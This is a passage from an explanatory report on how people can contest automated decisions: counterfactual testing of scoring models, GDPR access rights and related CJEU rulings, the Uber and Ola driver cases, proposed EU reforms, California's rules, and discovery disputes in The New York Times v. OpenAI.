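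His thresholds are also provisional. From informal testing, he estimates that rewording an application without changing its meaning typically moves a score by 2 to 5 percentile points. The 15-point criterion is well above this noise, but the 5-point criterion for borderline applicants is at its upper limit. He also estimates that a 10-point threshold would flag about 40% of altered inputs and a 20-point threshold about 8%. Regulators would have to measure these rates for each kind of system before relying on them.

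### Does a surprising result show that the decision was wrong?

Maria's test suggests that the model is faulty, but not necessarily that her score should have been higher. If the graduation year should make no difference, 0.42 and 0.71 cannot both be right, and the mistake could be in either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a similar point about common methods of explaining models. In one example, which uses a German credit dataset, a model rejects an applicant who asks for 1,344 but accepts the same applicant at 1,382. This looks absurd because a larger loan should be harder to get, but the error could be the acceptance rather than the rejection.

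Suppose, in a case adapted from their proofs, that a lender approves anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds 50%, and its model doubles low probabilities. An applicant whose true probability is 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender rightly rejects her. A very similar applicant whose true probability is 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The rejected applicant can prove that a tiny change would have got her the money, but the lender's only mistake was lending to the other applicant, whose true probability was also below 50%.

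This matters less if the complaint is discrimination. If the law forbids an employer to count age against applicants, a score that falls with age is evidence of a violation, whether or not Maria was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such complaints aside and consider only decisions that are wrong by the organisation's own standards. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse such a decision.

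One ground for contesting a decision is a mistake in the feature values, the facts about a person that the model uses as inputs. A lender might have attached a court judgment to the wrong person of the same name. If the model accepts the applicant once her record is corrected, the lender can defend the rejection only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see her feature values and run the corrected ones through the model. The paper therefore recommends that organisations disclose the values and allow a limited number of queries. Stewart's proposal would give her much the same tool, but her argument relies on the model being right about her true record, unlike Maria's use of a false date to show that the model is unreliable.

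People can also contest a decision by presenting relevant evidence that the model didn't use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might have early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. The software has no input for these, so she has to persuade a person that they change the conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and they think organisations should be most open to it when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the individual.

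### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Developers make many choices in training a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed that determines its starting point. A different seed can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but is wrong about different people.

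Suppose a lender trains five models by the same process and tests each on the same 100 past borrowers. It approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.60. The models give these results for one new applicant:

| Model | Correct on past borrowers | Estimate for the applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 0.72 | Approve |
| B | 80 of 100 | 0.66 | Approve |
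| C | 80 of 100 | 0.58 | Reject |
| D | 80 of 100 | 0.55 | Reject |
| E | 80 of 100 | 0.49 | Reject |

If the lender happened to choose model D, it rejects her. With model B, which is equally accurate, she would have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement by the smaller of the two shares:

*disagreement = min(share that approve, share that reject) = min(2/5, 3/5) = 40%*

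This is an estimate of the lowest possible chance that a model drawn at random from the lender's process is wrong about her. Three of the five models are wrong if she should be approved, and two are wrong if she should be rejected, so at least 40% are wrong in either case. The argument assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Five models give only a rough estimate, and small samples tend to understate the disagreement.

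The measure is less useful to the people it is meant to help because it doesn't show whether most models support the lender's decision. Suppose a lender has ten equally accurate models and rejects both Anna and Ben. Nine of the models would reject Anna, but only the one in use would reject Ben. The disagreement figure is 10% for both, though Ben has a much stronger complaint unless the other nine models share a mistake. A lender should therefore disclose how many models support its decision, not just the smaller share. The paper does guard against lenders picking models that agree with them, by requiring a random draw from plausible, high-performing models without reference to the applicant's data.

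Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to what they need to contest a decision. In their reading, the right to express a point of view includes submitting new evidence, and an explanation could include test queries and a statement of how uncertain the decision was. To accept this reading, courts would have to adopt a much broader idea of explanation than most computer scientists have used.

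### Gaming and trade secrets

An applicant with 50 queries might use them to write a more successful application instead of a complaint. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical model, and that standard tests for race, gender, age and disability need only 10 to 15. But an applicant who wants to game the model doesn't need to explore all of it. Maria learned from one query that newer technologies raise her score, and an applicant can find the cut-off on a feature with 1,000 possible values in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range.

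Applicants could also pool their results. Stewart suggests that organisations look for groups that submit identical sequences of tests, and that they cap queries at 10 a month across all of a person's applications. Read literally, this cap conflicts with the allowance of 50 and is too low for some of the standard tests.

Stewart also cites fair housing testing in the United States, where since 1968 pairs of testers who differ only in a characteristic such as race have applied for the same homes. He says landlords' fears of gaming did not come true. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the testers are mostly trained and don't receive a score they could learn to raise. For fraud detection and national security, where the incentive to cheat is strongest, he would let only licensed representatives, regulators or other trusted intermediaries do the testing.

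Organisations could also cheat by recognising the standard tests and returning steady scores for them while their live systems went on discriminating. Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators with unusual inputs, compulsory logs of any difference between test and live processing, and penalties like those for rigging vehicle emissions tests. An individual's right to test would then depend partly on audits by someone with much greater access.

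Companies also object that queries could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues concede this, and add that training several models and answering people's submissions would cost money. But they argue that the right to contest could otherwise become meaningless, and that an organisation unable to support it perhaps should not automate the decision. This is a good reason for companies to bear some cost, but it doesn't establish how much a regulator should require. Stewart's design addresses the secrecy objection more directly because people see only the model's scores, although enough pooled scores would still reveal something about how it works.

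### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual rights of this kind help most people. They first warned of a "transparency fallacy" in *Slave to the Algorithm*, which they describe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* as an illusion of remedy. They compare this fallacy with consent to data collection, which once protected privacy but became a formality as people clicked through policies they had not read.

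Edwards and Veale's argument rests partly on the time and persistence that access requests take. They say that mainly journalists and insiders use these requests effectively. Few people can get legal aid, and data protection authorities lack the staff to act for everyone. An explanation may also be no use, because most bias is unintentional and shows up only across many people's results. It often comes too late for the person who asked. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into impact assessments and better design before an organisation uses a system, and into agencies that act on people's behalf.

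Stewart's figures support the point about effort. He estimates that the 200 million Americans who use credit file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, and that organisations receive 2 to 5 GDPR access requests a year for every 1,000 people. He cites these rates to show that companies could afford counterfactual interrogation, but the rates also suggest that most people would never use it.

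Stewart tries to reduce the burden. In the most serious areas, such as jobs and housing, an applicant could request a standard set of tests, which would run automatically and produce a plain-language report. This would take her about as much effort as ordering a free credit report. Publicly funded testers would help with harder cases. Stewart admits that many people would still need professional help, and that his proposal addresses individual decisions, not systemic harm. It also wouldn't help anyone who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved, unless the organisation has to tell them, as Maria's rejection notice told her.

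US proposals for AI accountability had concentrated on systemic measures, such as audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for adding an individual right to contest, based on due process. An audit can find that a hiring tool is fair on average while one applicant's file still contains someone else's job history. That applicant has the strongest reason to look for the mistake and is often best able to recognise it. Edwards and Veale's objection therefore counts against relying on individual rights alone, but not against having them.

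Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether they consist of precise rules or a general standard, and by whether they focus on procedure or also give people substantive rights. Article 22(3) is a general standard about procedure. It sets no deadline, does not specify what evidence the person may see, and gives no test for when she should win. Stewart's proposal is closer to a set of rules, with its 30 days, 50 queries and fixed criteria for appeal. A company can comply with such rules mechanically and still treat people badly, but an applicant who invokes them knows what she can ask for.

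## What do people get when they ask for their own data?

People who ask a European company for their data may get a full copy, a partial copy or no reply. They seldom get a usable account of how the company used software to judge them, though Article 15 of the GDPR entitles many of them to one. Unless they sue, an access request is usually the best way to get the evidence that Article 22(3) does not provide.

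### How a request works

Suppose that an applicant in Europe suspects that hiring software scored her. Her request would go through these steps:

1. **She asks.** She can email the employer and needs neither a lawyer nor a reason. The duty to answer falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This is normally the employer, and sometimes the software company as well.
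2. **The employer confirms who she is.** It can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts.
3. **It replies within a month.** It can take two more months if her request is complex or it has many to deal with, but it must tell her so, with reasons, within the first month. The first copy is free.
4. **If it refuses, it explains why.** It has one month to give its reasons and to tell her where she can complain.
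5. **She complains or sues.** She can go to the national data protection authority, to a court, or to both. A court can award compensation for any damage, and an authority can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The employer must confirm whether it processes her data, give her a copy, and tell her why it uses the data, where they came from, who received them and how long it will keep them. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) divides Article 15(1)(h), the provision on automated decisions, into three rights. She can find out that such decision-making exists, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", and learn its significance and likely consequences for her.

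The right to know that automated decision-making exists partly helps an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her. She can ask any employer that turned her down, but she has to think of asking, and the employer has to answer truthfully.

A controller can refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Fees are otherwise tightly limited. Custers and Heijne note that in 2020 the Dutch authority fined a controller €830,000 for charging people relatively high fees to see their data. A controller can also withhold material, including trade secrets, if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, and national law can add exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations.

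### What an explanation has to contain

A copy of someone's data may not show what a model did with it. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) distinguishes access to data from explainability, the right to learn how a company used the data to judge someone. He imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 past borrowers, including the websites they visited, the food they bought and the music they played. One applicant, Alice, appears to have visited the New York Times website 50 times in one day. The lender assumes that a browser fault caused this and deletes the figure before scoring her. With only the raw data, Alice might blame her reading habits for a rejection they did not affect, and with only the cleaned data, she could not tell that the lender had removed anything.

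The CJEU dealt with this gap in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. An Austrian court later agreed that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, so CK had to go to court again.

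The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation differs from the applicant-led testing that Stewart proposes.

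The company that owes a person an explanation may not be the one that turned them down. In *SCHUFA* (2023), case C-634/21, a bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked Germany's largest credit agency about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. If the EU Court of Justice had accepted this, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the bank would have owed her one it could not give because it did not know how the agency calculated scores. The Court avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision.

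The same reasoning could apply to a company like Eightfold if a European employer relied heavily on its scores. An applicant's rights are less clear when the recruiter actually weighs the score against other evidence. Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation "at least" for decisions made solely by automated means, so whether it requires one for other decisions is open to argument. The applicant could still ask for the score as part of her personal data.

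### Trade secrets

Companies often answer that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law, as a general rule, excluded access that would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU rejected such a fixed rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

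Under this procedure, the company no longer makes the final decision about its own secrets. But the balancing starts only if an applicant complains about a refusal, and she must then trust an official to recognise which part of a scoring method matters to her case. The Court also left the balancing to be done case by case, so authorities in different countries may reach different results.

### Logs and lawsuits

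Access requests can also reach some logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), case C-579/21, an employee and customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer file in late 2013. In 2018, after the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest but would not name the staff.

The CJEU ruled that he could learn the dates and purposes of these consultations, but not the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, a court would have to consider the employees' rights. By the same reasoning, a job applicant could probably ask when and why software scored her file, but would find it harder to learn which recruiter ignored it. The ruling also depended on the bank having kept a log from 2013.

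People may use the data they receive to sue, and companies have fought this use harder than any other. In *FT v DW* (2023), case C-307/22, a patient won a free first copy of his records, which he wanted for a claim against a dentist he suspected of making mistakes. German law had let the dentist charge for the copy. The ruling gives someone harmed by an AI system a cheap way to gather evidence under Article 15 before deciding whether to sue.

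### The Uber and Ola drivers

Probably the fullest court test of Article 15 began in 2020, when drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, sued in Amsterdam. A British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported them. The companies had supplied some data, but the drivers thought it was too little to show how the apps managed them. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings.

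The drivers got little from Uber at first. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected most of their requests. It found some requests not specific enough, and did not think that being matched with passengers affected the drivers enough to require an explanation. It did order Uber to disclose passengers' ratings of the drivers without identifying the passengers. The drivers did better against Ola. The court found that Ola's software deducted money from their earnings without any human involvement and ordered the company to explain how. Ola also had to disclose data behind the "fraud probability score" that it gave each driver.

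In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers. Uber had to explain how it allocated rides and calculated fares, and hand over internal driver profiles and the labels staff had attached to them. Ola had to explain how it used fraud scores and profiles of drivers' earnings. The court rejected the companies' objections that the drivers were abusing the right of access by collecting data for a union campaign, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

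In another case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. Turki reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened inside the company, because the gaps in the evidence counted against Uber.

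Two drivers who won in court against Uber still did not get a proper explanation of why it had deactivated their accounts. In October 2023, about three years after they had gone to court, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for this failure. Uber's 2023 revenue was roughly $37 billion, so the penalty equalled less than ten minutes of revenue. A penalty of this size gives such a company little financial reason to hurry.

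Uber also handled ordinary requests poorly. In a decision announced in January 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €10 million after more than 170 French drivers complained. The authority found that Uber had buried its request form in the app, arranged drivers' data in a way that was hard to interpret, and not told them clearly how long it kept the data. Counts of refused requests would not include drivers who gave up before submitting the form.

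The Amsterdam cases show that people can use Article 15 to learn the working logic of a commercial system, but that they need a lot of help to do so. The drivers had a union, a specialist organisation and lawyers, and they knew from the start that an app managed their work. A rejected job applicant usually has none of these advantages.

### What companies send back

*How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann, 2020) reports on three rounds of requests sent between 2015 and 2019 to the companies behind 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. The researchers posed as ordinary users. Depending on the round, companies fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, while 19% to 26% could not be reached or never replied. Between 7% and 13% of replies contained misleading statements. Compliance fell between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the final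 round.

That study measured access to data in general. For *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (Norris and colleagues, 2017), researchers also asked about automated decisions. They sent 184 requests to public and private organisations in ten European countries under the law that preceded the GDPR. In 43% of cases they did not get their personal data, and in about 70% the organisation ignored the question about automated decisions or did not answer it as the law required. Some organisations may have made no such decisions, but the law still entitled the researchers to be told so.

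Ordinary people have found the replies disappointing too. In *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access*, Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) worked with volunteers who sent more than a hundred requests. Many organisations failed to comply, and the volunteers mostly did not feel they understood what organisations did with their data. The replies became more useful when the volunteers compared them, because a thorough answer from one company showed how little a similar company had disclosed. Comparing replies in this way is close to the collective use of access that Rodotà wanted in 1973.

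Between December 2020 and July 2021, Custers and Heijne surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, of which 21 replied, and then interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. The respondents thought that companies should disclose most kinds of information about automated decisions on request, but said that companies rarely or never disclosed most of them. Companies often cited trade secrets to block or restrict requests. These findings are based on what regulators and advocates had seen, not on a count of companies' replies, and people who get a good answer have little reason to contact either group.

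Regulators' findings are more favourable. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board coordinated an investigation by 32 national data protection authorities into how controllers apply the right of access. Its January 2025 report drew on answers from 1,185 controllers. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high, and large organisations and those that received many requests tended to do better. The authorities also found controllers that had no written procedure for requests, demanded too much proof of identity, or read the exceptions too broadly.

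The difference probably comes mainly from the methods. The Board's investigation relied largely on questionnaires in which organisations described their own procedures. An organisation can have a sound procedure and still send a poor reply, or interpret "personal data" so narrowly that it leaves out the score. The field studies assessed actual replies, so they are better evidence of what a person receives, though they are older and the app study covered only one kind of company. All of this work predates the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, so none of it shows whether explanations have improved since.

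### The case for refusing some requests

Companies have reason to complain about the cost of answering requests. An employee's request can cover years of emails, and someone has to find the messages, remove other people's data and check for legal privilege. Companies also need to check who is asking, because a careless reply can itself breach someone's privacy. Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested these identity checks by sending requests in the name of Pavur's fiancée, with her consent. Of the 83 organisations that held data about her, 24% released data without properly verifying the requester's identity.

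Pasquale reports that businesses are lobbying hard for narrow access rights, and that some experts think complex AI systems make it impossible to trace all the data behind an output. He replies that economic studies carefully measure the costs of data protection but only occasionally discuss its benefits. Unions, journalists and campaign groups have used access requests to expose practices that affect many people besides the requester. A company's costs depend partly on its own choices. A firm that lets customers download their data automatically spends little on each extra request, though automation helps less with emails or explanations of individual decisions.

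The clearest example of alleged abuse involves Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. A man living in Austria subscribed to its newsletter and sent it an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely signed up for newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation, a practice lawyers call "GDPR hopping". He said his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the harm the refusal had caused him.

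The Court of Justice of the EU decided the questions of law in March 2026. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), even a first request can be "excessive" if the controller demonstrates an abusive intention. The controller must show that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A court should consider why the person supplied the data, whether they had to, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. Public evidence that they had made many similar requests and claims can count against them.

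The judgment also limits what such claimants can gain. A person can recover compensation for a breach of the right of access only if they prove actual damage and their own conduct was not the determining cause of that damage. The local court in Arnsberg still had to apply these rules to the optician's case.

A controller that relies on this ruling too readily takes a risk. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* points out that an unjustified refusal can make the company liable, and datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* describes the threshold for abuse as strict and hard to meet in practice. The press release on the ruling lists the right to sue for damage among the rights that access helps people exercise, so someone who wants evidence of an actual harm is in a very different position from someone who provokes a refusal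 to claim compensation.

### The proposal to narrow the right

The European Commission wants to give controllers wider grounds for refusing access requests. Its proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it published on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A controller could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Under the Commission's explanatory text, overly broad requests would also count as excessive.

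EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for access on mere claims of abuse. Much would depend on how courts read "abuses". If any purpose other than data protection counted as abuse, the patient in *FT v DW* could lose the free copy, and the Amsterdam drivers would have faced a stronger objection to their union campaign. Westin and Baker would have recognised both the patient's and the drivers' purposes as central uses of access.

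Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, moved towards a narrower test. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), replaced the phrase about other purposes with a requirement of abusive intention.

| Text | When a controller may refuse or charge | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current law after *Brillen Rottler* | The request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, which can include a first request made with abusive intention | The abusive intention, if it relies on this ground |
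| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Also if the person abuses access for purposes other than protecting their data | Reasonable grounds to believe that the request is excessive |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Also if the person has an abusive intention | The abusive intention |

Most examples in the Council's draft, such as a person offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, resemble the optician's case. The draft says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. But another of its examples is a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A court could limit this to attempts to disrupt a case, but an employer might argue that it covers any employee who hopes to find evidence against the company. The employee would then have to argue about the purpose of the request before seeing any data.

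Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute analysis in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to estimate the proposal's effects. They took four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won, including those against Uber and Ola, and asked how each would have gone under the proposed rules. They concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge more refusals and seek legal help just to get information their employer already held. The analysis is a legal thought experiment by an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights. It considers only cases that workers or regulators won, so it can show what they might lose but not how many abusive requests the change would prevent.

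The Commission's side of the calculation is also incomplete. Turki reports that the Commission estimates the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers far more than access requests, and the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

In *Drucksache 34/26 (Beschluss)* (2026), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, goes further. It asks the Commission to consider allowing people only one free request every two years, and suggests excluding data they supplied themselves. Excluding that data would spare companies from returning documents people already have, but it could also hide errors in how software read them. For example, a job applicant might never see that software had recorded the wrong dates from their CV.

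Another part of the Commission's package would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to the trade union institute, this would have made it easier for Uber to defend its automated fraud checks. A deactivated driver could then have fewer grounds for objecting to the decision, even with a complete explanation of it.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council had expected to agree its position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position, which was expected in February 2027.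 Until the two institutions agree, people can rely on Article 15 as the courts have interpreted it.

The governments rejected one amendment that could have reduced access without changing Article 15. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. A hiring software company that knew applicants only by code numbers might then have said it held no personal data about them. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council chose to keep the existing definition.

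### California's version

California has adopted a similar right, but it applies in fewer cases and has weaker enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the rules in September 2025, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027. A person can ask why the business used the technology, how the technology's logic produced an output about her, and how the business used that output in its decision. The business normally has 45 days to answer and can take 45 more.

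In some ways these rules are clearer than Article 15. They require the business to describe the person's own result and what part a human played, which European applicants have had to establish in court. But they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't cover a decision if a recruiter understands the score, considers other information and has authority to change the result.

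Californian businesses can also leave trade secrets out of their answers. Unlike *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the rules do not require them to give the withheld material to a regulator, who would weigh secrecy against the applicant's right of access. An applicant cannot sue over a poor reply under California's privacy law, which allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. She can complain to the agency or the state's attorney general, but neither has to take up her case.

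## What does discovery bring out, and at what cost?

Discovery can bring out much more than an access request can, including internal messages, test results, records about other people, and employees' testimony under oath. But in US federal courts it normally starts only after someone has sued, and a hard-fought case can cost each side millions of dollars.

### From complaint to sanctions

Defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and judges often delay discovery until they have ruled on that request. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court said that bare conclusions do not "unlock the doors of discovery". A plaintiff therefore needs some facts from other sources before they can get information from the company.

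Derek Mobley had few such facts when he sued Workday, and his first complaint failed in January 2024. In his next complaint, he described applying for a job in the middle of the night and receiving a rejection email at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour later. Partly because of that timestamp, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that software had turned him down, and in July 2024 she let part of the case proceed to discovery.

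A company must keep evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. It then has to suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. Before then, it can usually delete its records unless a statute requires it to keep logs. An applicant who takes two years to find out that software scored her may therefore sue before the legal deadline but find that the company has already deleted the records.

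Once discovery opens, each side can demand documents, put written questions and take depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A company must choose someone to testify on its behalf about specified topics. That person has to learn the information the company has and can't avoid questions just by claiming not to remember. Requests must be relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. Communications with lawyers for legal advice are mostly protected from disclosure.

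Some of the most useful answers from discovery are simple. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to provide a list, which no applicant could have compiled, of the customers that had switched on HiredScore, a set of AI features Workday had acquired. The list was meant to let the plaintiffs work out who might belong to the age claim.

Judges can issue protective orders that limit who sees the evidence and what they may do with it. They can also punish a party that doesn't comply, under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge may make the party pay the other side's fees, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat a disputed fact as proved. The rule is stricter about lost electronic records. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may do only what is needed to cure the harm. To presume that the lost records were unfavourable, the judge must find that the party meant to keep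 them from its opponent. (The EU's new product liability rules also contain a presumption against companies that withhold evidence.)

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar cases, and together they now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). They want to prove how much of their journalism OpenAI used in training and how often ChatGPT reproduces it (the parties call this regurgitation). OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence on both points.

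The training data came first. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court had OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in one room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped a temporary drive the Times was using incorrectly, and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

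The longer dispute was over ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the chatbot answered. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts in *Order* that she refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve all of them. On 13 May she ordered it to keep every log it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent".

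The general duty lasted about five months. In October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) ended it in an agreed order, although OpenAI must keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified.

Meanwhile the publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details, then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations instead. Wang ordered it to produce the full sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

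By then OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly 950 for each conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more legible version on 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended. The publishers say that even this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, the terms they would most want to search for.

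In January the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on regurgitation, and learned enough to ask for two more collections of conversations. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both, one of 78 million logs and the other of 10 million. She found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Monaco and that its lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation. They should therefore show what ChatGPT did without the filter. The 20 million sample is better evidence of how ChatGPT uses articles it fetches from the web while answering.

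The same order gave the plaintiffs parts of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. An earlier order covered Slack messages about the deletion of books obtained from Library Genesis, a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). No access request would produce either. But in February 2026 a judge protected OpenAI's communications with its lawyers from discovery. *Privilege Preserved*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Sterne Kessler, says a company can deny deliberate infringement without disclosing the legal advice it received.

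### The accusation of hidden search tools

Monaco testified again in April 2026. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI based on his testimony (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI could search for their work all along, through an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They also allege that by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, OpenAI had already assembled the 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them. Yet in 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks.

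The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say that after they sued, it deleted billions of consumer conversations and nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. It also compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They say the deletions continued after the May 2025 order and removed more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million. OpenAI replaced these, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. By those figures, it replaced about 9% of the sample, slightly less than the 10% the publishers claim elsewhere in the motion.

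OpenAI denies all this. In 2025 it told the court that it had not deleted user data in response to the lawsuit, and that the publishers had never tried to show that the tens of billions of conversations it still held were unrepresentative. In August 2026 it accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine in heavily litigated cases.

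So far the court has found that the witness was badly prepared and that the first version of the sample was unusable, but not that OpenAI lied or destroyed evidence on purpose. Some of the contradictions may also be smaller than they look. A company could have tools to check 78 million prepared conversations for copied text and still be unable to search tens of billions of compressed ones. But this wouldn't explain why OpenAI spent months arguing about the effort of preparing 20 million conversations without mentioning the 78 million it had ready.

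When the publishers asked about that collection in May 2026, OpenAI said it had been available for inspection since April 2025 on the machine that held the training data. If so, the publishers had access to the evidence for a year without knowing it was there.

The sanctions the publishers want would largely decide the facts. OpenAI could not rely on the sample of 20 million logs, the court would find that ChatGPT's logs showed "substantial and systematic" copying, and the judge would tell the jury that this finding was binding. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Rijo reports that in early November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was fair use, an exception to copyright that could defeat much of their case.

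Discovery has also embarrassed the plaintiffs. OpenAI says the Times deleted evidence of its extensive use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also says that in October 2026 the court granted its motion over a study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without disclosing it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

### Other people's conversations

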